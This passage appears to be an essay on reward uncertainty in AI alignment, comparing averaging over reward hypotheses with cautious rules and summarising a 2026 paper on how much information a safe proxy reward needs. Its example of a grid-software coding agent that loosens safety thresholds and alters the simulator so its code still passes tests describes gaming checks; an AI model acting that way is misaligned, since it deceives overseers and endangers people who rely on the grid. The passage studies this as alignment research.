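Abram Demski wrote *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) in reply to earlier posts in which Armstrong defended averaging. He asks why a mixture of nearly right rewards would be safe if a nearly right reward is dangerous to optimise hard, since the mixture is just another nearly right reward. This is literally true for linear rewards, because averaging over the hypotheses is the same as using a single reward with the average weights.

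A mixture gives the robot some reason to hedge, but Demski thinks the incentive is weak. Suppose all rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the true hypothesis has a probability of 40%. An action worth −1 under the true hypothesis and 1 under all the others averages 0.2, which beats an action worth 0 under every hypothesis. The true hypothesis would need a probability above one half to rule this out in general.

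Armstrong answered in the comments that the example assumes an intended reward that is roughly linear in resources. If that reward instead falls steeply when something essential is lost, the average reflects the drop. With a reward of −10 instead of −1, the dangerous action averages −3.4 and the robot rejects it. Demski expected plausible hypotheses to agree on much, because they all generalise from the same data, but doubted that this would be enough.

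Demski also objects that averaging is clearly the best policy only if the probabilities are right, or at least if the truth is among the hypotheses. Armstrong answers by defining the intended reward as the result of a procedure for working out people's preferences, and by using a set of hypotheses so large that it must contain that result. Demski replies that a practical system may have to use a smaller set. His objection is sound, but it doesn't favour the cautious rules, which fail in the same way when every hypothesis shares an error.

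The third step of Armstrong's argument seems to me its weakest, because a designer may have a good reason for caution that she can't quantify. Alice may know that robots often fail on unfamiliar ground, but not how often, or how much worse lava is than mud. Armstrong acknowledges that people may be too clever when they try to account for all their preferences, and that a plain minimum might then be safer in practice. This is the best case for lasting risk aversion towards things that no opponent controls. It still doesn't favour a strict minimum, since the soft minimum also guards against wrong probabilities and doesn't sacrifice everything for a tiny chance of a repair.

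The loss from this kind of caution can shrink over time. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses an agent that is averse to uncertainty about its model of the world. On average, the agent's valuation falls below the true value by an amount that grows with its risk aversion and shrinks as data accumulate. But driving on dirt gives Rob no evidence about lava, so his loss won't shrink with more trips unless somebody tells him what lava is worth.

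### How much caution

A designer who can't state the trade-offs still has to choose τ, λ or q. Armstrong argues in *"How conservative" should the partial maximisers be?* that there is no principled way to choose. He considers pessimistic agents and quantilisers, which pick at random from a top fraction of their options instead of taking the best one. At one extreme the agent maximises its proxy, and at the other it acts randomly or with total caution. Nobody knows how well it does at the settings in between, because measuring that would require the intended reward. The best setting in one possible world may be disastrous in another, and the designer may not know which world the agent will face.

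This can happen in the three-action problem. Suppose a designer must choose q for the tail average in advance, and wants the robot to take the Road in two situations that differ only in the probabilities of the hypotheses.

| Probabilities of H1, H2, H3 | Choice at q = 20% | Choice at q = 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 94%, 3%, 3% | Road | Shortcut |
| 50%, 10%, 40% | Stay | Road |

In the first situation the robot takes the Road only if q is between about 4% and 27%, and in the second only if q is above 50%, so no single value of q makes it take the Road in both.

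Armstrong's clearest example is an AI that finds an unexpected red button connected to nuclear weapons. The right action depends on whether the button starts a launch or cancels one. Suppose the wrong choice scores −1,000, the right one scores 0, and there is a 60% chance that the button cancels a launch. Pressing it averages −400 and leaving it alone averages −600, so an averaging agent presses it. Both actions have a worst case of −1,000, so the worst-case rule ranks them equally unless one of them serves as the reference point, in which case it favors that one. The agent needs to find out what the button does, because being more cautious won't settle which action is right.

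The same difficulty came up in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. Armstrong had suggested combining possible values conservatively, for example by adding their logarithms. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, imagined one hypothesis on which he always wants a high bank balance, and another on which he wants a low one after some arbitrary date. After that date, the two hypotheses leave no room for compromise. Armstrong agreed that the method fails for strictly opposed values and called it a placeholder. He would ignore the reversal unless something in Filan's behaviour suggested it, which again means improving the probabilities assigned to the hypotheses.

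*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* suggests instead that the level of caution should depend on the stakes. A self-driving car that detects a strange object on the road should treat it as a hazard and slow down or change lanes. A robot vacuum cleaner that detects a strange pattern on the floor risks much less and can carry on. The designer sets the level of caution through η, the weight the planner gives to the mean.

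Averaging can produce the same contrast without η, so high stakes alone don't require a cautious rule if the rewards include them. Suppose carrying on has a 5% chance of a mistake. The reward is 1 for either machine if there is no mistake, and if there is one, it is −10,000 for the car and −5 for the vacuum cleaner. Carrying on then averages about −499 for the car and 0.7 for the vacuum cleaner.

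Large losses do make errors in the probabilities more dangerous. The car should carry on only if the chance of a mistake is below about 0.01%, while the limit for the vacuum cleaner is about 17%. A designer might reasonably trust an estimate that the vacuum cleaner's risk is below 17%, but nobody can estimate the risk from an unfamiliar object on the road to within a hundredth of a percentage point. This is a better reason for giving the car a more cautious rule, and it suggests setting the level of caution by how far the probabilities might be wrong as well as by the size of the losses.

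*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* ties τ to the KL penalty for language models, but developers still have to choose the size of that penalty.

### When a fixed objective ends in catastrophe

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy ask how much a designer must tell a highly capable agent before the agent can safely maximise a fixed reward. The question bears on both sides of the dispute. Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. This creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. A less competent agent could not have got such changes into the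 software.

They prove a lower limit on the information about the intended reward that a safe proxy must contain. On a scale where the best reward is 1, let s be the lowest acceptable average reward, and let u be the average from optimising an unrelated objective, plus half its standard deviation. Let a be the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. Then

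bits needed ≥ (1/a) × [s log₂(s/u) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − u))]

The bracket is large when safe outcomes are extremely rare. The factor 1/a appears because most outcomes a designer might specify will turn out to be unattainable, so she has to provide many alternatives.

How alarming this limit is depends on the values of s, u and a. With s = 0.5, u = 0.01 and a at one in a million, the bracket is 2.3 bits and the limit is 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, which any large set of human preferences exceeds. Marklund and colleagues are concerned with much rarer safe outcomes. They suggest that specifying one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one blackout reveals nothing about a similar one. A second theorem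 allows for perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes and gives a limit of the same form.

The theorem applies directly to one kind of averaging, in which a robot computes its average reward once and then maximises that fixed proxy in every new environment. Calculating the average correctly doesn't help, because the proof starts with proxies that equal their own posterior mean. The theorem also covers Armstrong's minimum, since taking the lowest reward for each outcome produces a single fixed reward function. It doesn't cover a planner that takes the minimum over expected rewards, because which hypothesis counts as worst then depends on what the robot can do in its environment, but this doesn't prove that such a planner is safe.

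But the theorem doesn't cover a robot that keeps updating its average. Such a robot could learn from its surroundings as well as from the designer, for example by noticing that ordinary, unambitious behaviour usually turns out well. If its prior were right and it took all this evidence into account, it would do at least as well on average as an agent that knew nothing, because it could always choose the ordinary behaviour. This supports Armstrong's view that the problem is in the beliefs, but it requires a correct prior, which Demski doubts anyone can supply. Marklund and colleagues see learning preferences during use as a promising remedy but leave open when it would prevent a catastrophe.

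For fixed proxies, they prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can provide, some proxy does better than uninformed behaviour if the agent pursues it with the right amount of pressure. The result requires only that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. The proof doesn't give the designer a way to find the right amount of pressure.
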